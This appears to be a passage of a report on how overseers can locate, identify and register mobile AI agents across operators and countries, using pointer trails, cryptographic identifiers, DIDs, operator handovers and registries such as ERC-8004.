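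In a broadcast, the searcher queries every host to find the agent. If it queries them one at a time, the agent can move from a host not yet queried to one already queried, and be missed. Baumann considers broadcast searches unusable in large systems because they require too many messages. He also describes a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, that limits the search to a "region", a set of hosts that belong to the same person or organisation.

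In *Mailbox-Based Scheme for Mobile Agent Communications* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2002), each agent has a mailbox that can be on a different host from the agent. The agent can leave the mailbox at home, take it on every move, or take it only when expecting many messages far from the mailbox. The mailbox can forward messages to the agent, which must then report each move, or the agent can fetch them. If the agent fetches them, the mailbox doesn't need to know where the agent is, so an overseer could deliver a notice to the shop's agent without finding out where it runs.

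### A trail of ten moves

Suppose the purchasing agent has moved ten times, so that ten former hosts each hold one pointer. If each host keeps and honours its pointer with probability 0.95, independently of the others, an overseer can follow the whole trail with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each host is 95% reliable and hosts fail independently, the chance of following an agent is 77% after five moves and 36% after twenty. For a 95% chance of following it through ten moves, each host would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

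A home server needs an update for every move, but a search depends only on the latest update. If operators report each move with probability 0.95 and the server is available 99% of the time, the overseer gets the right answer with probability 0.94, however many times the agent has moved. If an update is missed, the next reported move corrects the record. But if the server is lost permanently, every agent that depends on it becomes hard to find at once. An unreported move is also easier to overlook than a missing pointer. With a missing pointer, the search stops at a host that has no record of where the agent went, so the overseer knows that something is missing. A home server that missed an update still returns the old host as the agent's current location.

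Baumann calculated how often a search would work if machines and connections failed every 50 hours on average and took half an hour to repair. A trail through 50 hosts would be usable 50% of the time and a database 96%. These figures come from a formula, and nobody measured them on a running system. He preferred a combination he called the shadow, in which the agent leaves pointers but also reports to a fixed place at regular intervals, which makes the older part of the trail unnecessary. With a report every six minutes and about 50 moves between reports, he calculated that a search would work 95% of the time.

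Wojciechowski also mentions repairing the trail by storing each piece of location information on several consecutive hosts. If each of the ten hosts in the example holds pointers to the next two stops, the trail breaks only when two neighbouring hosts fail. The chance of following it rises from 0.60 to about 0.98, provided the overseer knows the first two hosts. But A would then have to learn where B sent the agent, as well as that the agent went to B.

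The calculation also assumes that each host keeps or deletes its pointer independently. If one company owned all ten hosts and either kept every pointer or deleted them all, the probability would be 0.95 however long the trail was. With separate owners, one uncooperative owner can greatly lower the probability. If nine hosts each have a 0.99 probability of keeping their pointer and the tenth has 0.30, the combined probability is only 0.27.

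### When the hosts are rivals in different countries

The research mostly assumed that hosts follow the rules. Wojciechowski and Sewell, in *Nomadic Pict*, designed a system for personal assistants that follow staff around a computer science department, on a network under single management with no internal firewalls. They leave security aside, and their programming language does not represent administrative boundaries. Baumann assumes that machines fail only by crashing and always recover. The Object Management Group's standard, *Mobile Agent Facility* (2000), allows for software from different vendors, but vendors that agree on a common interface may still have no reason to keep records for one another.

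Operator A has just lost a customer and may not want to keep a pointer to B, even though doing so takes little effort. The pointer would show anyone who asks which competitor the shop chose, and A may have promised to delete the shop's data. A company can also give a false answer, which a crashed machine in these models cannot do. A single false pointer may send an overseer to a host in the wrong country, and the trail from there may look intact.

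Borders also slow the search. A German court can compel A to name B, but it may need help from authorities in Singapore to get an answer from B. If B has passed the agent on, the overseer has to start again in a third country, because under a pure pointer scheme only B knows the next stop. *Reliable Communication for Highly Mobile Agents* (Murphy and Picco, 2001) shows a technical version of this problem, in which a message can follow a moving agent forever without reaching it, even on a network without faults.

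Alouf and colleagues showed that, in their model, such a chase stays under control only if the average time a message needs for one step is shorter than the average time an agent stays on a host plus the average time it takes to move. Their model is for computer messages, but the comparison is useful for legal requests too. If each request takes 120 days, and the agent stays 30 days with each operator and takes one day to move, the condition fails because 120 days is longer than 31. On average, the overseer then falls further behind with every request. Faster computers would not help, because the delay is in the legal process.

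When the hosts belong to many companies, it is unclear who should receive a broadcast, and operators outside the overseer's jurisdiction may ignore it. The broadcast could also warn an operator with something to hide. A home register avoids the chain of requests, but somebody trustworthy has to run it and operators abroad have to report to it. A number issued by a national authority would have the same problem. For the Tartu agent, the shop owner may be the best person to run the register, since she stays the same when the operator changes. She would still need B to tell her when the agent moves between B's servers.

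Mobile phone networks show that rival hosts can cooperate to track something that moves between them. When a subscriber travels, a foreign network reports the phone's presence to the home network, even though the two companies may have no common owner. The foreign network does this because it has a contract with the home network and wants to be paid. The subscriber also wants to receive calls, which requires the network to find the phone. But a purchasing agent that only places orders can do its job without being found, so its new host gains little by reporting its location.

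Overseers could change that by making reports a condition of being able to act. Baumann describes a scheme in which each agent has a limited supply of "energy" that it uses for computing time and services. When the energy runs out, the agent has to contact a database for more, and the database records where it is. Mole, a system built at Stuttgart, terminates an agent that gets no more energy. The shop owner's bank could do something similar by renewing the agent's permission to pay each week only after B states where the agent runs. The bank would still have to trust B about the location, and the agent could move an hour after the renewal.

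## How can an identifier travel with the agent?

If PA-47 is to still work after the move to Singapore, it cannot depend on anything that operator A keeps, such as a server, an account or a domain name. It could depend on a cryptographic key instead. A private key is only a number, so it works on any machine but is also easy to copy.

### Identifiers made from keys

The simplest method computes the identifier from the public key. The agent's software generates a private key *k* and a public key *K*, and the identifier is a hash of the public key, ID = H(*K*). A supplier that wants proof can then use a fuller version of the random-number check for credentials:

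1. The supplier sends a fresh random number *n*.
2. The agent returns *K* and a signature, made with *k*, on a message that contains *n*, the supplier's name and the time.
3. The supplier checks that H(*K*) equals the identifier it has on file, and that the signature fits both *K* and the message.

The matching hash ties the public key to the identifier. Because *n* is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer. The supplier's name stops a dishonest supplier from passing on another supplier's random number, collecting the agent's answer and placing an order in the agent's name. None of this involves a network address, so the agent can still answer after moving from Frankfurt to Singapore.

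An identifier of this kind lasts only as long as its key. If a thief copies *k*, the shop has to give up the identifier and whatever reputation it has gained. The alternative is to link the identifier to a key through a record, which might list *K*₁ as the key for PA-47 and later *K*₂. The identifier then survives a change of key, but whoever can edit the record controls the identifier. Who has that power matters a great deal when an agent moves between operators.

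Some systems derive the identifier from the agent's first key and keep a log of key changes, each signed with the previous key. An entry can also contain a hash of the next key. The operator keeps that next key in a safe until it is needed, so a thief with the working key cannot appoint a successor. But the rightful holder, operator A, could still cheat by signing one entry that hands the agent to operator B and another that hands it to a different company. Each version of the log would look valid by itself, so suppliers need a shared copy of the log or an independent witness that accepts only one successor.

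### Two agents with one key

When B copies the agent before Christmas, both instances hold *k* and pass the same checks. If each instance orders kettles, it looks like one agent ordering twice. A complaint about one instance applies to both, and revoking *k* stops both.

A signature counter can expose some copies. Some security keys add one to a number with each signature, so a supplier that receives number 312 after number 315 may be dealing with two copies. The counter does not show which copy came first, and it does not help if the copies deal with different suppliers. B would do better to generate a separate key for each instance and give each instance a credential that names PA-47 as the common origin. Suppliers would still have to trust B not to copy those keys, unless hardware prevents it.

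### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardised a format for decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which their owners control through keys. A DID consists of the letters "did", the name of a method, and a string that the method defines. Software uses the DID to find a document listing its currently valid public keys. W3C (2022) made version 1.0 a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, in July 2022, and emphasised that DIDs do not require a central registry. The specification also covers how people create, update and deactivate DIDs, as the civil-society project CADE explains in *W3C publishes candidate standard for decentralized digital identifiers*.

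How well a DID travels depends on its method. A did:key DID encodes the public key itself, so a new key means a new DID. With did:web, the document sits on a website, and its controller can replace the keys at any time. But the DID contains the site's domain name, so it stops working if the shop loses the domain. Other methods keep the document on a blockchain or in another shared log.

W3C compares DIDs with mobile phone numbers, which subscribers can now usually keep when they change company. Phone numbers are portable because regulators require phone companies to consult shared records of which company serves each number. The comparison is a little generous, since nobody requires the Polish wholesaler to look up a DID.

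The shop owner's bank might issue its signed statement about the agent as a verifiable credential, a W3C format. Version 2.0 of the format's data model became a W3C Recommendation in May 2025. In the earlier example, the bank's credential contained the agent's public key, so it would have to lapse when that key did. If the credential names a DID instead, suppliers can look up the current key, and the credential stays usable after the handover. But B then inherits a €2,000 limit that the bank granted while A was the operator. The bank can avoid this by also naming the operator in the credential and issuing a new credential after each handover.

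A DID does not reveal who is behind it. Beyer (2026) argues in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* that existing identity systems authenticate software without a durable link to the human who authorised it. A credential from the shop owner could supply that link if suppliers can read it. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products for agent identity use incompatible credential formats and rely on different authorities, so a credential that worked with A's software may need reissuing for B's.

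Some of the standards work is unfinished. The revised specification, *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny and Longley, 2026), became a Candidate Recommendation in March 2026, which means that W3C considers the text mature and wants developers to test it. A separate specification for looking up DID documents reached the same stage in August. That specification needs two independent implementations of every feature before it can become a standard, according to *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026), from the marketing news site PPC Land.

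### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, an IETF effort, has the narrower purpose of letting a website verify which company or product sent an automated request. Operator B's software signs parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting, and adds the web address where B publishes its public keys. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature.

A successful check identifies B, which may use one key for a thousand customers' agents. After the handover, the purchasing agent's requests carry B's web address instead of A's, so a supplier sees one visitor disappear and another arrive. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes authentication of the end user, interfaces for programs, communication between agents, and the tracking or rating of particular bots. The group's work would therefore apply if the Tartu agent orders through a supplier's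 ordinary web shop, but not if it uses an ordering interface built for software.

The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier and Major of Cloudflare and Google, became a working-group document on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft and is behind schedule, since the charter set April 2026 as the date for submitting the specification for approval. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different system that lets a website admit bots and limit their requests without tying a request to a particular sender. An overseer could not use that system to follow an agent from one operator to the next.

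### Three ways to fake an ID

Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold for a supplier to rely on an ID attached to an order. The ID must be as its author created it, the named author must really have created it, it must belong to the instance that sent the order, and the supplier must trust the author. There are known types of attack on the first three, and existing technology offers some defence against each.

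| Threat | In the Tartu case | Counter suggested by Chan and colleagues | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone changes the limit in the ID from €2,000 to €20,000 on its way to the supplier | TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites | An intermediary that decrypts the traffic can alter an unsigned ID |
| ID spoofing | A fraudster writes an ID and claims that A issued it | The author signs the ID, and a trusted third party confirms whose public key it is | A fraudster may deceive the third party |
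| Instance spoofing | A fraudster attaches the shop's genuine ID to orders from his own agent | A signature that binds the ID to each output, as the C2PA standard binds statements of origin to media | Anyone with a copy of the key can bind the ID to any order |

None of these countermeasures helps if the owner lends the ID willingly. Chan and colleagues think owners may hesitate to do this because a borrower could lastingly damage the ID's reputation. They also point out that an agent with a good ID can buy something and pass it on, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor, and they see no easy way to prevent that.

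Weak verification can also hurt innocent people. If services rely on IDs that attackers can fake, an attacker's agent can send spam in someone else's name, and the accused user may lack the expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as the only evidence.

### A registry that binds identifiers to hardware

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes keeping keys in hardware to make them harder to copy. The newest version, from October 2026, describes one worldwide register. Competing companies called registrars would enrol agents in it and issue them short-lived credentials, an arrangement borrowed from the domain name system.

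A typical identifier is urn:aid:global:id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg, which Drake reserves for documentation. The 20 letters after "id" come from an alphabet of 19 consonants, which allows 19²⁰ ≈ 3.76 × 10²⁵ combinations, or about 85 bits. The registry draws the letters at random and rejects conspicuous patterns, such as a letter three times in a row. The alphabet omits vowels and digits so that no identifier can spell a word or resemble a telephone number. Otherwise, people might register thousands of identities and keep the attractive ones. The identifier contains no issuer, date or place, and the registry never reassigns it. An agent can also have a readable nickname, or handle, such as "crusty".

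The register binds this identifier, which is not derived from a key, to one or more keys. Five tiers describe how well each key is protected.

| Tier | Where the key is | Can someone copy it? | Does each identity need its own physical device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip (TPM) in a physical machine | Very hard | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | Very hard | Yes |
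| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | Hard if the vendor's attestation confirms the protection; otherwise unknown | No |
| Virtual | A simulated chip or protected key from a cloud company | Depends on the cloud company | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Yes | No |

The last column concerns mass registration. At the Sovereign and Portable tiers, someone who wants a thousand identities needs a thousand devices. At the other tiers, software or a cloud company can generate more keys, so a separate key does not prove that there is a separate device.

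Enrolment at the Sovereign tier goes roughly like this:

1. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for a key that the chip derives from a secret seed.
2. It encrypts a random value that only this chip can recover. The chip uses the value to authenticate its replies.
3. At the registrar's request, the chip re-creates the certified key and creates a separate signing key from a fixed template. The authenticated replies show that both keys come from the same chip and that the signing key cannot leave it.
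4. The registrar hashes the certified public key into a fingerprint, and the registry checks that no other identity has ever used that fingerprint.
5. The registry creates the record and allocates the identifier.

For a Portable identity, the registrar uses the token's serial number from the manufacturer's attestation and asks the token to sign a fresh random number. At the Virtual tier, the registrar relies on evidence from the cloud company, and at the Declared tier it only asks for a signature. At the Enclave tier, the registrar may accept the first key it sees if the platform offers no suitable attestation, and Drake acknowledges that a software key could pass the same procedure.

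### Harder to copy, harder to move

The Tartu agent's key is held in A's security chip and cannot move with the agent to Singapore. To remain the same agent in the register, it needs a second key on B's hardware. The old key authorises the addition, B's device goes through enrolment, and a single update adds the new key and permanently disables the old one. Drake calls this migration. It works well as long as the old machine is running and its operator cooperates.

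The tiers restrict where the agent can go. Drake divides them into three groups: Sovereign with Portable, Enclave with Virtual, and Declared alone. An identity can have keys from only one group at a time, and it can move to a stronger group but never to a weaker one. Suppose A enrolled the agent with the chip in its own server, while B rents virtual machines from a cloud company. B's simulated chip belongs to a weaker group, so PA-47 cannot move there. B has to obtain an accepted physical device, or the shop has to start again with a new identifier. The rule stops an attacker from using a weak key to take over a strongly protected identity, but it also excludes many of the machines people ordinarily use to run agents.

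Scale is another problem, since each chip supports only one Sovereign identity. An operator running a thousand customers' agents on one server could enrol one agent with the server's chip, but would need 999 tokens to give the others comparable protection. Drake also allows an irreversible hardware lock, which ties an identity to a single device. A surgical robot might need that, but it would prevent the purchasing agent's identifier from ever moving to another device.

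Protecting the key in hardware also doesn't limit how many agents can use it. If B runs both December copies on one server, both can get signatures from the same chip. A copy on another continent could do the same over the network if B lets it. Drake concedes that malicious software on the agent's own machine may be able to use the key in this way. Drake wrote in the May 2026 version that a hardware key cannot be "extracted, cloned, or transferred", but qualified this in the October version by adding that control follows the hardware and whoever holds the device can sign.

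The draft contains no procedure for a change of operator. Its "Registrar Transfer" changes only the company that issues the agent's credentials. One of the agent's active keys must sign the request, and the old registrar normally cannot block it. The register does not record who operates the agent, so a handover from A to B would appear only as a change of device. If A handed over its server or posted its security token to Singapore, the record would not change. The shop owner has no formal role, because the registry acts on signatures from the agent's keys, and A holds those.

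Agent Identity Registry System is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it has no formal standing in the standards process. Web Bot Auth also began as individual drafts, such as Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, before a working group took over the text. Drake has a commercial interest in the system because he runs 1id.com, a registrar for it, and registrars could charge for handles. The two services he lists as accepting its credentials are also his own. In the October version, the reference registry's interface can create identities and check availability, but it does not yet carry out the other operations, including transfers. Drake had tried the new chip enrolment on four chips.

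### From operator A to operator B

No adopted standard covers the whole handover, but the parts already exist. Suppose PA-47 is a DID whose document the shop owner controls, and the handover will take place at noon on 16 November. While A stops taking new work and saves the agent's state, the parties deal with the identifier as follows:

1. Two weeks ahead, A sends the shop owner and B a signed notice with the open orders and every account, password and credential that the agent uses. Anything that A leaves out may still work for A afterwards.
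2. The shop owner signs an authorisation with a key that A has never held. It names PA-47, both operators, the time and the monthly limit, so nobody can reuse it for another agent or a later date.
3. B generates a new private key on its own machine and signs a random number from the shop owner to prove possession. A's private key stays where it is, so the two operators never share one.
4. At noon the shop owner replaces A's key with B's in the DID document. The bank revokes the credential that names A and issues one that names B, and the suppliers cancel the old passwords.
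5. A, B and the shop owner sign a lineage entry. It contains hashes of both public keys, the time, a hash of the saved memory, and a hash of the previous entry.
6. The shop owner sends her suppliers a signed notice that PA-47 has a new operator and a new key.

The replacement in step 4 should be a single update. If the shop owner removed A's key an hour before adding B's, nobody could order for the shop in that hour. If she added B's key an hour before removing A's, both operators could order, and each might spend the full limit. Even with a single update, a short overlap may remain because some suppliers will have stored the old document. Credentials that stay valid after a key is revoked cause a similar problem, which is one reason Drake recommends access tokens that last about five minutes.

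Revocation doesn't stop A from signing with its old key and putting any date on the signature. If a supplier receives an order on 20 November that is signed with A's key and dated 15 November, the supplier should go by the time of arrival or ask for a timestamp from an independent service.

In step 5, A's signature confirms what it handed over and when, B's shows that it accepted responsibility from noon, and the shop owner's shows that she agreed. An auditor can use the hash of the memory to check that B started with the file that A saved. The October complaint stays attached to PA-47, and the keys show whether A's or B's instance signed each order.

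Suppliers should be wary of the notice in step 6. Fraudsters already send invoices with "new bank details", and they could fake a message about a new key in the same way. The wholesaler should look up PA-47 using the DID it already has on file, and ignore any link or key in the message.

### When A is hostile, bankrupt or keeps a copy

If A refuses to take part, the shop owner can still authorise B, check B's key and put it in place of A's in the DID document. She will lack the list of open orders, A's signature on the lineage entry and perhaps the agent's memory. The identifier survives, but its history has a gap, and B may have to rebuild the rest from the suppliers' records. The owner is much worse off if A controls the DID document, because A can then refuse the change or assign PA-47 to a company of its choice.

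Drake's registry would give a hostile A even more power. Any active key can authorise permanently decommissioning an identity, so an operator with the only key could do this to PA-47 before leaving. The shop owner could protect herself by enrolling a second key at the start, in a security token if A uses a physical chip, or in her laptop's secure enclave if A uses a cloud machine. She could then add B's device and disable A's key, but A's key has the same powers and A might disable hers first. Drake's optional "sponsor hold" would help because the registrar would have to release each such change, and it might telephone the shop owner first.

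A bankrupt operator may be willing to help but have no staff left, in which case the liquidator can sign for A if the machines are still running. If the only key was in a chip that has failed, nobody can regain control of the identity in Drake's registry, even with a contract or proof of ownership. Drake chose this rule so that attackers cannot take over an identity by pretending to have lost a device.

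If A keeps a copy of the agent, revocation limits what the copy can do under the name PA-47. Suppliers that look up the current key will reject the copy's orders, but suppliers that stored the old key or still accept an old password may accept them. A also keeps whatever is in the memory, such as the prices the shop negotiated, and can give the copy a new key and enrol it as a new agent with a clean record. A signed promise from A to delete the files can't prove that A deleted them, but it gives the shop owner a claim for breach of contract if the copy turns up.

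If the shop owner loses her own key, she may be unable to move PA-47 to another operator without the current operator's help. To guard against this, she could set up the DID document so that any two of three keys can change it, keep one herself, and leave the others with her bank and her accountant. Many small businesses will probably let the operator hold the keys instead, and won't realize how much control this gives the operator until they try to leave.

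## What must a registry record, and can it stay accurate?

A supplier that looks up PA-47 after the handover finds operator B's public key in the DID document, but no company name, country, or person to call if the agent starts placing an order every minute. A registry is a maintained record that links an identifier to these details. An overseer can rely on it only if it has the right fields and somebody updates them soon after each change.

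### The fields an overseer needs

According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an agent's identity should bind together its operator, service address, model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. That list suits a supplier deciding whether to accept an order. An overseer who may have to stop the agent also needs to know its principal, host location and lineage, and who can switch it off.

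The table shows how each event affects eight fields. "Check" means the old value may still be right, but somebody has to confirm it.

| Field | New host, same country | New operator | New country | New model | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Same | Same | Same | Same, or a new part for the system | One per copy, linked |
| Principal | Same | Same, but should consent | Same | Same | Same |
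| Current operator | Same | Changes | Check | Same | Check |
| Host location | Changes | Check | Changes | Check | One per copy |
| Model | Same | Check | Check | Changes | Same |
| Authorisation | Same | Changes | Check | Check | Split between copies |
| Lineage | Same | Add the handover | Same | Add the change | Add the parent |
| Contact for stopping | Check | Changes | Check | Same | Check |

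*SAGA* (2025), a research design in which a central provider registers agents, records each agent's host location as a device name, IP address and port. The provider checks that this combination is unique, so even a move between two servers in one room requires an update. An overseer would often need only the country and the name of the cloud company, which change less often.

Each entry also needs both the date the change took effect and the date someone recorded it. Suppose operator B takes over an agent from operator A on 16 November, but the registry doesn't show this until 23 November. If the registry keeps old values, a court can still establish that B was the operator on 18 November. But a supplier who tried to stop the agent that day would have called A. A late entry therefore does more harm to an emergency stop than to a later investigation.

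Not every field has to be public. AI Frontiers, for example, suggests that counterparties could query only selected parts of a profile held by a third party.

### Registries that advertise and registries that hold to account

Most existing agent registries help people and programs find agents. In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, a file called an Agent Card describes an agent's abilities. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), the card also states which kinds of input and output the agent supports and how to authenticate to it. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes how such registries developed from fixed files on an agent's own domain, through searchable interfaces, to signed records that several registries can share.

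An operator has good reason to keep an agent's advertisement current, because customers can't reach the agent at an old address, but it has no such reason to publish a complaint. The Tartu agent buys goods and sells nothing, so its operator may never list it.

In a registry meant for accountability, the operator may gain from a wrong entry while the victim loses. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) share Beyer's objection that current protocols do not tie an agent to anyone answerable for it. They also object that the protocols do not show whether anyone validly granted the agent permission to act. They propose a registry in which every agent is a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person.

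Other legal scholars have reached registration by different routes. Kolt (2026) starts from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Its usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and he doubts that they will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. A registry would mainly serve visibility, but liability depends on it too, since a wholesaler who wants to sue needs the defendant's name. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration of agents, like registration of the most capable models, as part of the infrastructure needed to make and apply legal rules.

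A narrower option is to register only companies. The American bill S. 5051 would have providers of AI agents register and certify that they comply with the bill's duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. Such a register needs few updates. It could show that A and B are both registered providers, but not which of them runs PA-47 today.

### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registry of agents with three tiers, modelled partly on company registers and on the numbers that identify securities and businesses:

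- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration creates a legal object with defined attributes. It also confers legal protections, so that people have a reason to register voluntarily.
- Full registration requires a surety bond, a guarantee that pays out if the registrant fails to meet its obligations. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, would administer the bond. The registrant also adopts a Ricardian contract, a legal text that software can read as well, to govern disputes.

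Limited liability is the main incentive to register, though courts could set it aside for abuse, as with an A-corp. Werbach expects the registry to provide the information insurers need, and thinks insurance and registration could then sustain each other without a government mandate.

The shop owner might choose standard registration to cap her losses, and the Polish wholesaler might insist on full registration before accepting large orders. A basic entry would help neither much until someone added an operator and a contact. Voluntary registration is less plausible for operators who expect complaints. They can stay out, or register an agent with almost no money behind it and enjoy limited liability until a court intervenes. The protections would also have to depend on accurate entries, because otherwise an operator could register once, keep the protections and never report a handover.

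### Four ways to keep a registry

| Model | Who may write | Who checks | Who can delete | When A hands the agent to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single public body | Officials, after an application | Officials, mostly from documents | Officials, who would normally keep closed entries | A and B file papers, and officials change the operator |
| Federation like the domain name system | Competing registrars, for their customers | Each registrar, under common rules | A registrar or the central registry | The holder approves the change, and the name stays the same |
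| Private registry of a cloud company | The customer's administrators | The customer, and the cloud company for facts about its own machines | The administrators or the cloud company | The entry normally stays in A's account, and B creates another |
| Blockchain registry (ERC-8004) | Anyone who pays the network fee; later the owner and its delegates | Nobody before publication | Nobody can delete the history; the owner can change the file it points to | The owner transfers a token, and earlier feedback stays with the entry |

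A public body can demand documents and fine people who lie, but its power is weaker abroad, and operators may register in a lenient state. Officials would also struggle to read every application for agents that exist for only an hour.

The domain name system spreads the work over many registrars. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates it, requires registrars to make their customers correct contact details within seven days of a change, and a registrar can suspend the name of a customer who wilfully fails to. Registrars typically test an email address or telephone number, which shows that somebody answers but not who that person is. Drake's draft borrows this structure. Dyson's *A critical and timely question* describes a plan by the organisation ACF to run a new domain ending, .agent, as a registry for "public" agents. She compares its function to that of the American regulator that makes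 listed companies publish audited accounts.

Unlike the other three, a cloud company can observe which of its machines a program runs on without waiting for a report, and it can switch the machine off. It can no longer observe the agent once the agent moves to a competitor's cloud. A payment company may be able to follow the agent for longer. *AI Agent Registry* (Lopez, 2026) describes a scheme in which Visa vets agents, issues each a unique key and keeps a list of approved ones. Visa could recognise the Tartu agent's key as easily in Singapore as in Frankfurt, but only when the agent pays through the scheme.

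### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 is a useful test of an open registry because anyone can read all its entries. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in *ERC-8004* (August 2025), and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026.

To register an agent, its owner calls a program on the blockchain that creates a sequentially numbered token and records a link to a file stored elsewhere. The agent's full identifier combines the blockchain's number, the registry program's address and the token's number. Under the specification on Ethereum's site, an entry should include a name, a description, an image and the addresses where others can reach the agent. The specification does not require a principal, an operator's legal name, a host location, a model or a contact for stopping the agent. Owners can add such details, but the registry does not verify them. De Rossi and colleagues' first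 draft also left users to check that the web domain in an entry belonged to the agent.

The specification uses "operator" for an account that the owner has authorised to manage the token. That account need not belong to whoever runs the agent.

If the shop's entry belongs to A, A can transfer the token to B. The registry then clears the address that receives the agent's payments, so A does not keep receiving B's income. But A could also give B the private key of the account that holds the token. B would then control the entry, and the registry would show no transfer. A related proposal, ERC-8217, ties an agent's entry to another token. According to the text on Ethereum's site, whoever buys that other token controls the agent, while the ownership record in ERC-8004 never changes. An overseer who reads only the ERC-8004 record would miss the sale.

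Lopez objects to transferable tokens because an owner can sell an agent's reputation, or abandon a bad reputation and register again. His company, RNWY, sells non-transferable identities, so he has an interest in the argument. A non-transferable token would prevent an open sale, but the owner could still hand over the account's private key, and anyone could still create a new account. It would also obstruct the honest handover from A to B, unless the shop owner held the token from the start.

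### How many entries are agents?

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473: 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain, 50,985 on Base and 32,343 on Ethereum. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 386,665 on 26 blockchains on 3 August. The difference between these totals does not measure growth. Xiong and colleagues read the registration events directly, whereas Jin and colleagues took their data from a public interface, and their August figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than the May figures.

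Both totals count registry entries rather than working agents. Xiong and colleagues found a valid registration file and at least one declared service for 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, or about 12,000 of the 173,473. On Ethereum, 53% of entries never had a link to a file. Most owners who added a link later did so within a day, which suggests that the remaining empty entries will stay empty.

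The registered owner is often a platform. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Olas, another platform, keeps 605 identities in a shared contract. Just 446 bulk transactions created almost half of all entries on Ethereum. An overseer who traced an entry to its first owner might therefore reach a company that never ran the agent.

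The feedback in ERC-8004 would be a natural place for the wholesaler's complaint about cancelled orders. However, at least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came without proof of payment or a link to a task. The deployed registry also accepts almost any number as a score and averages the scores by default. If an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, a single rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

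moves the mean to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it to zero. The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027. An earlier version of the specification limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent's side to authorise each reviewer, which would have blocked this attack but also let an operator refuse critics.

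Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test to separate reserved identities from live agents, and want feedback to refer to a verifiable interaction. A variant on the Concordium blockchain adds a status for each agent and a way to revoke it, which would let an overseer tell a withdrawn agent from a neglected one.

### Aircraft and ships

Aircraft registers are a common model for agent registries. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registered it, and no two states can validly register it at the same time. When an American owner sells an aircraft, the old registration certificate ends, and the buyer sends the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) an application and proof of purchase. If the aircraft is moving to a foreign register, the FAA first removes it from the American one and notifies the other country, which issues a new tail number.

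An aircraft's tail number changes when the aircraft is registered in another country, but investigators can connect the old number with the new one because the manufacturer's serial number stays on the aircraft.

Ships have a better identifier. Under International Maritime Organization (IMO) rules, most large seagoing ships carry an IMO number, which stays with the hull through every change of name, owner and flag. Ships on international voyages also carry a Continuous Synopsis Record, which lists the flag state, the registered owner, any company that charters the ship without a crew, and the company responsible for safe operation. When the flag changes, the old flag state sends a copy of the record to the new one, and nobody may erase earlier entries. A similar record for PA-47 could have separate lines for the shop owner, the operator and the cloud company.

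The comparison with ships fails because an agent has nothing like a hull to inspect, so two instances can present the same papers. A ship is in one place at a time, and building a second one takes months and a shipyard. Harbour inspectors can also compare the number on the hull with the ship's papers.

Aircraft registers go out of date even though aircraft have to land, need maintenance by licensed mechanics and broadcast their position in much of the world's airspace. In 2010, the FAA acknowledged that it lacked reliable information on about a third of the roughly 357,000 aircraft on its register. It responded by making registrations expire unless owners renewed them.

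### How often is an entry wrong?

Suppose an agent's operator changes at random, on average every *T* days, and each change appears in the registry *D* days late. The entry is wrong whenever at least one change has occurred in the last *D* days. For random changes, the probability that none has occurred is e^(−D/T), so

share of time wrong = 1 − e^(−D/T).

This assumes that the agent does not return to its previous operator in the meantime.

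| Average time between changes | Delay before each entry | Share of time wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 28 days | 1% |
| 30 days | 7 days | 21% |
| 30 days | 1 day | 3% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 63% |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 4% |

The first row might describe an aircraft. The second uses the seven days that ICANN allows for updating contact details, which is reasonable for domain names but too long for an agent that changes operator every month. If an agent moves once a day on average and the registry takes a day to update, the entry is right 37% of the time, and only because random moves leave some gaps longer than a day. If the agent moved at noon every day, the entry would always be wrong.

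Errors add up across fields. Suppose that, besides the monthly change of operator, the host changes every 10 days and the registry is updated one day late, and the model changes every 60 days and the registry is updated seven days late. If the changes are independent, at least one of the three fields is wrong 36% of the time (1 − e^(−0.45)).

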